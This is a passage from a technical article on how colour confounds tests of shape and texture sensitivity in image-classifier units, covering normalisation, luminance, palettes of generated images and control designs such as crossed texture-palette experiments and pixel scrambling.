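| Information used by the new output layer | Accuracy in the trained colour category | Accuracy in other colours |
|---|---|---|
| shape alone | high | high |
| colour category alone | about half, because two objects share the category | low |
| shape and colour category together | high | low |

The results mostly matched the last row. Accuracy was high throughout the trained colour category and usually dropped sharply outside it. If an apple and a duck shared a colour category, the output layer could tell them apart by shape, but it tended to misclassify an apple in a colour from another category.

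This shows that a simple classifier can use both kinds of information from the final layers. It doesn't measure how much the original network relied on colour, because the researchers trained the new output layer on drawings in which colour always helped to identify the object. Training that layer on objects in random colours would probably have made it rely more on shape.

### What "texture" includes

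Many studies test whether classifiers rely more on shape or on texture. A common method uses style transfer to combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. If the classifier labels the image "elephant", the researcher counts the decision as based on texture. But the transferred surface includes the elephant's grey colour as well as its wrinkles, so "texture" in these studies often means surface pattern and colour together.

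Combining colour with texture can change whether a researcher classifies a network as biased towards shape or texture. Suppose that a classifier adds up the evidence from each cue, and that the outline contributes 1 to "cat", while the wrinkles and the grey colour each contribute 0.6 to "elephant". The total for "elephant" is 1.2, so the researcher classifies the network as biased towards texture, even though the outline is the strongest single cue. If the colour evidence is removed, the total for "elephant" falls to 0.6, below the 1 for "cat".

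Different designs separate the cues to different degrees:

| Design | Colour | Surface pattern | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary style transfer | replaced | replaced | kept |
| style transfer applied only to luminance | kept | replaced | kept |
| photograph converted to grey | removed | kept | kept |
| silhouettes in 12 colours | varied | removed | kept |
| filled drawings in many hues | varied | nearly absent | varied |

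Comparing the first two designs would show how much of a "texture" decision depends on colour. Silhouettes and filled drawings avoid the problem by leaving out most of the surface pattern, but they differ more from the photographs the networks trained on.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) treats colour as a separate cue, suppressing shape, texture and colour in turn and comparing the losses of accuracy. This avoids using images whose cues indicate different objects. In these tests, convolutional classifiers relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. Modern training methods reduced this reliance, as did newer designs such as ConvNeXt (a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers) and vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and combine information across them). These results concern classification decisions,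 so they don't establish whether the middle layers of the newer networks combine colour and form as those of the older networks do.

The 2026 measurements by Jiang and colleagues showed that greyscale conversion isolates colour well. Blurring is less selective because it removes both fine patterns of light and dark and narrow borders between colours, so a loss of accuracy on blurred photographs may partly reflect a loss of colour contrast. An experimenter could separate the two effects by blurring only the luminance of a photograph in one test and only its colour in another. The same pair of images would also show whether a boundary detector such as unit 345 depends more on fine texture or on sharp changes of colour.

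## Unnatural palettes as a confound in synthetic images

Researchers often study texture or shape with synthetic images, such as drawings, computer renderings, photographs repainted in another style and pictures from image generators. These images can contain colours, or combinations of colours, that are rare in the network's training photographs. If a red checkerboard excites a unit more than a photograph of brown fur does, the cause could be the checks, the red or both. The unnatural palette is then a confound, because it could explain the result by itself.

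### Extreme colours after normalisation

Most image classifiers normalise each colour channel, as Fu did, with the average and standard deviation of the training photographs:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The table applies the usual ImageNet figures to three colours. The last column gives the output of a filter that computes red minus the mean of green and blue.

| Colour | Pixel (R, G, B) | Normalised values | Filter output |
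|---|---|---|---|
| pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 2.25, −2.04, −1.80 | 4.17 |
| muted red | 0.60, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.50, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.75 |
| mid-grey | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.42 | −0.24 |

Pure red produces 5.5 times the output of muted red when the texture is the same. If an experimenter compares pure red stripes with a photograph of muted red bricks, the difference in output will therefore include this effect of colour as well as any effect of texture.

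On raw pixel values, the same filter outputs 1 and 0.225, a ratio of only 4.4. Normalisation increases this ratio because the average training colour is slightly reddish, and subtracting it lowers both outputs by the same amount, which is a larger share of the smaller one. Mid-grey gives a negative output for the same reason, so a grey background in a rendered image isn't quite neutral for this filter.

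*Single and Multiple Illuminant Estimation Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network that estimates the colour of the light in a scene. Its first layer has 240 units with 1 × 1 filters. Each corner of the RGB cube (black, white and the six pure hues) strongly excited several of these units. A 1 × 1 filter can't detect a shape, so a drawing in any pure colour would strongly excite some units in such a layer, whatever it depicted.

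### Other properties that change with colour

Pure hues differ greatly in luminance. The grey formula used earlier applies to the pixel values stored in an image file, which are not proportional to light. For linear light, the physical intensity that a display emits, the standard weights are

luminance = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

| Yellow | Cyan | Green | Magenta | Red | Blue |
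|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Pure yellow has about 13 times the luminance of pure blue. A grey with a stored value of 0.5 has a luminance of 0.21, almost the same as pure red. Against a background of that grey, a yellow shape has a strong light edge, a blue shape has a dark one, and a red shape has almost no luminance edge. The uniform hue sweep by Engilberge and colleagues covered this whole range of luminance.

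*Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) reports that luminance strongly influenced how a convolutional network represented plain blocks of colour. The network gave dark colours similar representations even when people would see clear differences in hue and saturation. The study suggests that the RGB encoding may be responsible, because it separates dark colours less well than light ones. A hue test with dark colours could therefore underestimate a unit's sensitivity to hue.

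Matching luminance in linear light doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network receives stored values. Pure red (1, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 0.58, 0) have the same luminance, but a unit that adds the three channels gets 1 from the red and 0.58 from the green. A safer test shows the red–green border at many brightness ratios. A unit that adds weighted channels and compares the two sides will stop responding at one ratio, while a colour-contrast unit should keep responding at all of them.

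Chroma also affects edge contrast. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) designed an edge unit that adds the absolute changes in each channel, so that opposite changes cannot cancel. With equal channel weights, a pure red square on mid-grey gives a step of 0.5 in each channel, for a total of 1.5. The muted red from the first table gives steps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, for a total of 0.35. The unit therefore responds about four times as strongly to the vivid square, even though it has no preferred hue.

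The background can cause part of a unit's response. Fu points out that if a unit responds to a magenta bar on green, the experimenter can't tell whether the bar, the background or the combination caused the response. Fu therefore set the background to zero after normalisation, so that its products with the first-layer weights are also zero. In ordinary pixel values, this background is a slightly warm grey of about (124, 116, 104). The first layer's constants can still affect later units, so the response to a blank background should serve as the baseline.

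Raising saturation can damage texture as well as change colour. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.4), differ by 0.2 in every channel. Doubling each pixel's distance from its own grey level gives (1.1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.3). The display limit clips 1.1 to 1, so the difference in the red channel falls to 0.1. In an earlier test of colour-shifted images, Le and Kayal observed that clipping made some minor features more prominent and some prominent ones unrecognisable. They therefore attribute the loss of accuracy in that test to structural changes as well as colour.

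A colour can also be unusual even when each of its channel values is common. Light grey (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and purple (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) both differ from mid-grey by 0.2 in every channel. In photographs, the channels mostly rise and fall together, as they do in the light grey. Measured in standard deviations along Lucid's colour axes, the purple is about seven times as far from mid-grey as the light grey is. Checking each channel's average and spread would miss this difference.

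### Unusual inputs from altered photographs

Edited photographs can also have unnatural palettes. A grey copy keeps the pattern of light and dark but has no variation in colour, which is rare in a collection of mostly colour photographs. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) tested networks that detect whether a photograph has been cropped, at saturation levels from grey to exaggerated colour. Performance was best at the original saturation, which the paper attributes to the other levels making the images less like those the network was trained on. A lower response to a grey copy may therefore reflect both the loss of a colour that the unit uses and the unfamiliarity of an image without colour.

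Rotating hue in HSV preserves saturation and value but can reverse a luminance edge. A rotation of 180° turns a lemon-yellow pixel of (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) into a blue of (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), and its grey level, by the usual formula, falls from 0.76 to 0.34. Against a mid-grey table, the lemon changes from a light object to a dark one, and an ordinary edge unit may respond differently for that reason alone. Harris and colleagues trained on hue-rotated images, so their training data included the new colours, but an ordinary pretrained network has not been trained this way.

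The effect of swapping two channels depends on which two are swapped. The brownish orange used earlier, (200, 100, 50), turns blue if red and blue are swapped and yellowish green if red and green are. Along Lucid's colour axes, the orange and the blue are about equally far from a grey with the same channel average, but the yellowish green is 1.8 times as far. Fu's colour rotation index averages over all six channel orders, so it mixes fairly ordinary colours with rarer ones.

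### Palettes of photographs, paintings and generated images

Deciding whether a palette is unnatural requires a reference collection of images. *Reconciling the statistics of spectral reflectance and colour* used THINGS, a set of 26,107 photographs in 1,854 object categories, and acknowledged that critics could question the naturalness of any such collection. For a trained network, the best reference is its own training set, because a colour that is common outdoors may be rare in those images.

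*Visual Discomfort and Variations in Chromaticity in Art and Nature* measured colour contrast in pictures of natural scenes as the average difference in chromaticity (colour apart from luminance) within each picture. The values ranged from 0.0021 to 0.0198, with a mean of 0.0056, and 97 per cent were below 0.010. Two sets of abstract art had higher averages and varied more.

A painting can have a natural palette. *The color of fruits in photographs and still life paintings* compared 108 slides of still lifes with 41 colour-calibrated photographs of fruit. In one Cézanne painting, the colours clustered in two opposite quadrants of a colour space based on signals from the eye, and dark colours outnumbered light ones. Natural images have similar biases. Artistic style is therefore a poor guide to a stylised image's palette, which needs to be measured.

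In *CoDA*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 photographs sampled from ten public collections, including ImageNet, with more than 60,000 images from each generator they tested. They counted how often each RGB value and hue occurred. The photographs had smooth, broad RGB distributions, while the generated images had sharper peaks and lower entropy, meaning their values were concentrated in fewer parts of the range. The generated images' hue distributions also had isolated spikes at a few dominant hues.

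Some of these differences could have come from differences in subject matter, so for each generator, Jia and colleagues also took 2,000 real images and generated a picture with similar content and composition for each one. The RGB distributions still differed clearly.

In *CHROMA*, Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) calculated the correlation between each pair of colour channels in windows of 7 × 7 pixels, using photographs and generated images with similar subjects. The distributions of these correlations differed from one generator to another, and the differences were clearer in RGB and CIELAB than in HSV. They point out that a generator can reproduce each channel's distribution while still getting the relations between channels wrong.

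These studies disagree on whether generated images are too vivid. Jia and colleagues describe many palettes as "concentrated or muted", while *PoseDreamer* (2026) describes the output of models trained on web images as oversaturated and attributes this to retouched pictures online. Both descriptions can be accurate, because concentration and saturation are separate properties. A palette of three beiges is as concentrated as one of three pure colours, but much less saturated.

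A generator's settings also influence its colours. Many generators use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between a prediction made with the text prompt and one made without it. In a simplified version that acts directly on pixels,

result = u + w × (c − u)

where u is the colour predicted without the prompt, c the colour predicted with it and w the strength of the guidance. If u is mid-grey, c is a muted red of (0.60, 0.45, 0.45) and w is 5, the result is a vivid red of (1, 0.25, 0.25). *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) interprets an experiment on coloured digits in this way, with guidance pushing colours away from grey and towards the corners of the RGB cube. Those are also the colours to which linear first-layer units respond most.

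*PDMD* (2026) shows how much the choice of colour measure can matter. It reports average chroma in CIELAB, and a saturation figure that divides average chroma by average lightness, for videos from a model called Wan2.1:

| Number of generation steps | Chroma | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.5 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 1.233 |

Saturation was more than twice as high in the 4-step videos as in the 50-step ones, but chroma was only 28 per cent higher. Dividing chroma by saturation gives an average lightness of about 37 for the 50-step videos and 22 for the 4-step ones, so much of the rise in saturation came from the images being darker. *PDMD* gives no comparable figures for photographs, so its results can't show which setting is more natural.

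### Evidence that palette changes unit responses

A measurable difference in palette need not have a large effect on a unit. In *Chroma Clues*, Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess (2026) trained a simple classifier on colour features to tell generated images from natural ones, and it averaged 93.27 per cent accuracy in tests of generalisation. The differences are therefore consistent, but they may be small, because even small differences can allow accurate detection if they recur in most images.

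Uhlenbrock and colleagues also tested LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares a pretrained network's responses to two images. They added random noise to one channel at a time and found that noise in the luminance channels changed the score much more than noise in the colour channels. The network's features therefore seem less sensitive to fine noise in colour than in luminance. This experiment has little bearing on how units respond to an unusual overall palette, because a large red area is a very different stimulus from fine noise.

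Le and Kayal provide more direct evidence. They drew edges at several angles in random colours and measured how well units in the first five convolutional layers of VGG-16 distinguished them from random noise. Even with the best threshold for each unit, no unit in the second layer exceeded 63 per cent accuracy. In the third layer, the best unit for each angle reached 87 to 98 per cent.

Many units that could detect an edge still responded very unevenly to different colours. Among the units that performed better than chance, about 15 per cent had a standard deviation larger than their average response. For such a unit, one random choice of colours could produce a strong response to an edge and another almost none. Random colours also vary in luminance and contrast, so the experiment doesn't show which aspect of the colouring is responsible.

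Le and Kayal replaced photographs with their negatives, in which light becomes dark and each hue becomes its opposite. In the second layer of a ResNet trained on small ImageNet pictures, the average change in response was 72 per cent of the average original response, and accuracy fell from 52.4 to 11.6 per cent. When Le and Kayal built their edge units into the first layer, the change at that layer was 30 per cent, and accuracy fell from 44.1 to 42.5 per cent. Large changes in early responses can therefore accompany large classification errors, although a negative alters luminance as well as palette.

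The networks with more variable edge responses lost more accuracy on negatives, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.99 on the two image sets. But half of the networks had the special edge units, and these networks had both steadier responses and smaller losses. The correlations therefore mainly reflect the difference between the two designs and don't establish that steadier edge responses would reduce the loss in an ordinary network.

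In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) compared how the 64 units in the last dense layer of an InceptionV3-based network responded to pairs of real and generated scenes, with at least 793 pairs in their main tests. For units whose label matched an object in the scene, the real image gave the stronger response in 66 per cent of cases when the generator worked from text alone, and in 74 per cent when it also received the real image.

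The share rose to 96 and 92 per cent when Sen Sarma and colleagues selected units that responded to the real image at 80 per cent or more of their maximum. This selection exaggerates the difference, because almost any other image, even another photograph, would tend to excite those units less. The experiment also didn't isolate colour or test early or middle layers. Repeating the measurements after giving each generated image the palette of its real counterpart would show how much of the difference colour explains.

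*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* offers evidence that colour alone does not explain why CLIP separates human and AI-generated paintings. The two groups differed in their blue channel and in how much pixel values varied within an image, but these differences were modest compared with their separation in CLIP. Colour can change a unit's response without being the main reason a network represents synthetic images differently.

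### Crossing texture with palette

A crossed design can separate the effects of texture and palette. The experimenter shows two textures, such as fur and bricks, each in a natural and a saturated palette. The two versions of each texture have the same luminance pattern.

One way to make them is to start with a grey texture and add colour that leaves the grey level unchanged. For a reddish tint, each pixel becomes

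(R, G, B) = (L, L, L) + s × (0.70, −0.30, −0.30)

where L is the pixel's original grey level and s the strength of the colour. By the usual grey formula, the added colour contributes almost exactly zero. At L = 0.5, a strength of 0.2 gives a muted (0.64, 0.44, 0.44) and a strength of 0.7 gives a vivid (0.99, 0.29, 0.29).

Bright pixels limit how strong the tint can be. At L = 0.8, the red channel reaches 1 when the tint strength s is only 0.29. Using s = 0.5 throughout requires keeping L at or below 0.65 in all four images, which may mean reducing the texture's contrast. These limits differ for other tints, and matching in linear light requires converting the stored values first.

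These invented responses of one unit show how to analyse the result:

| Invented responses | Natural palette | Saturated palette | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Bricks | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | |

- The main effect of texture is 6.5 − 3.5 = 3.
- The main effect of palette is 7 − 3 = 4.
- The interaction is (9 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 2, so the saturated palette raises the response to fur by 2 more than it raises the response to bricks.

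An experimenter who compared only saturated fur with natural bricks would find a difference of 7 and might attribute it all to texture. When both textures use the natural palette, the difference is 2.

The interaction doesn't prove that the unit detects a special combination of fur and vivid colour. The saturated palette has a slightly larger relative effect on bricks, multiplying the response by 2.5, compared with 2.25 for fur. A unit that multiplies a texture signal by a colour signal would produce a similar table. A rectifier can also create an interaction, as in the example of round and square objects, so the experimenter should record the sum before the rectifier where possible.

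Four pictures are too few for a general conclusion. The experimenter needs many examples of fur and bricks at different positions and scales, with several hues for each palette. The variation among examples then indicates whether the effects are reliable.

### Matching the colour statistics

The crossed design can show that palette matters, but "saturated" may still combine several differences from natural colour. One control gives the synthetic images the channel averages and covariances of the training photographs. For a single channel, the adjustment is

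new value = natural average + (natural deviation / synthetic deviation) × (value − synthetic average)

Suppose the synthetic red channel has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Matching it to the ImageNet mean of 0.485 and standard deviation of 0.229 changes a red value of 1 to 0.485 + (0.229 / 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.71. The full version also matches the covariances between the three channels. If the unit still prefers the synthetic texture after this change, extreme colour values are a less likely explanation.

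Linearly adjusting a synthetic image's colours to match the averages and covariances of photographs can't correct every palette. The colours in a photograph vary in three dimensions, which requires at least four colours. An image with two colours varies only along the line between them, and no linear adjustment can change that. Even when the covariances match, the colour distribution may have a few sharp peaks instead of a smooth range, and colours may appear in unnatural places, such as blue on fur or orange on sky. Clipping out-of-range values after the adjustment can also change the averages and covariances again.

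### Grading the chroma

Another control increases chroma in small steps, from grey to a limit taken from the training photographs. The limit could be the 95th percentile of chroma among pixels of similar hue and lightness. If the response to fur is stronger than the response to bricks at every step, the texture preference doesn't depend on extreme colour. If the preference appears only beyond the limit, it has little relevance to ordinary photographs.

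The recolouring method of Flachot and Gegenfurtner suits this control because it can vary the chroma of one segment at a time. However, a more colourful segment also contrasts more with its surroundings. Changing the surroundings by the same amount would keep the colour difference constant, but the overall palette would change more. Neither version fully separates chroma from contrast, so the experimenter should compare both.

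### Scrambling the image

Shuffling an image's pixels preserves its palette exactly and destroys its texture. If a unit responds as strongly to the shuffled image as to the original, its response doesn't depend on the original texture. A weaker response is harder to interpret because shuffling creates fine noise, which may inhibit the unit. Shuffling also puts many different colours side by side, which may excite a colour-contrast detector.

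Shuffling larger blocks creates fewer new borders but leaves some of the texture inside each block. Another option is to shift each of the waves that make up the image by a random amount, using the same shift in all three channels. This preserves the strength of each wave and the correlations between the channels but tends to smooth out peaks in the palette. A vivid two-colour pattern may turn into a mixture of intermediate colours, so the scrambled image no longer controls for the extreme colours of the original.

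### Comparing with the best natural response

Fu divides a unit's responses to bars by its responses to natural patches, and responses to synthetic textures can be judged the same way. A response of 9 is modest for a unit that reaches 30 on photographs but extreme for one that reaches only 6. In the second case, the unit responds more strongly to the synthetic image than to any photograph in the collection, and the experimenter should test whether colour is the reason.

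The palette can be unnatural even when the ratio is below 1. For example, an unnatural colour might raise the response to a poorly matching texture from 5 to 20, when the best natural response is 30. The ratio also depends on the collection, which, as Fu notes, may lack the image that would excite the unit most. Photographs contain some vivid colours too, so the unit's best natural patches may also have unusual colours.

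An untrained copy of the network provides a further check. If saturated colours raise the responses of its random filters by a similar factor, much of the effect probably comes from larger input values. Harris and colleagues found that even random networks respond more strongly to hues at the extremes of the colour channels. A larger effect in the trained network would suggest that training contributed, although the two networks may also differ in the overall scale of their responses.

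### The case for unnatural images

Unnatural images are useful because they can isolate the cause of a unit's response. Photographs of grass, for example, can't show whether its colour or its texture excites a unit. Fu argues more generally that the complexity of natural images makes it harder to identify what drives a response. A red–green border with equal luminance is among the clearest tests for a colour-contrast detector, even though it may be rare in photographs.

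This advantage depends on changing one property at a time. Comparing a vivid red checkerboard with brown fur doesn't isolate texture, because colour, luminance and edge contrast may also differ. The checkerboard is more useful when compared with a plain red square, a grey checkerboard and a muted red checkerboard.

How well the results apply to photographs depends on the layer. In the first layer, a unit's weights and constant determine its response to every image, so a test with vivid colours can predict its response to muted ones. In later layers, a unit's response may level off or begin only outside the range of the training photographs, as with the hypothetical unit that responds to colour only when the colour gap exceeds 0.9. Repeating the test with muted colours would reveal such behaviour.
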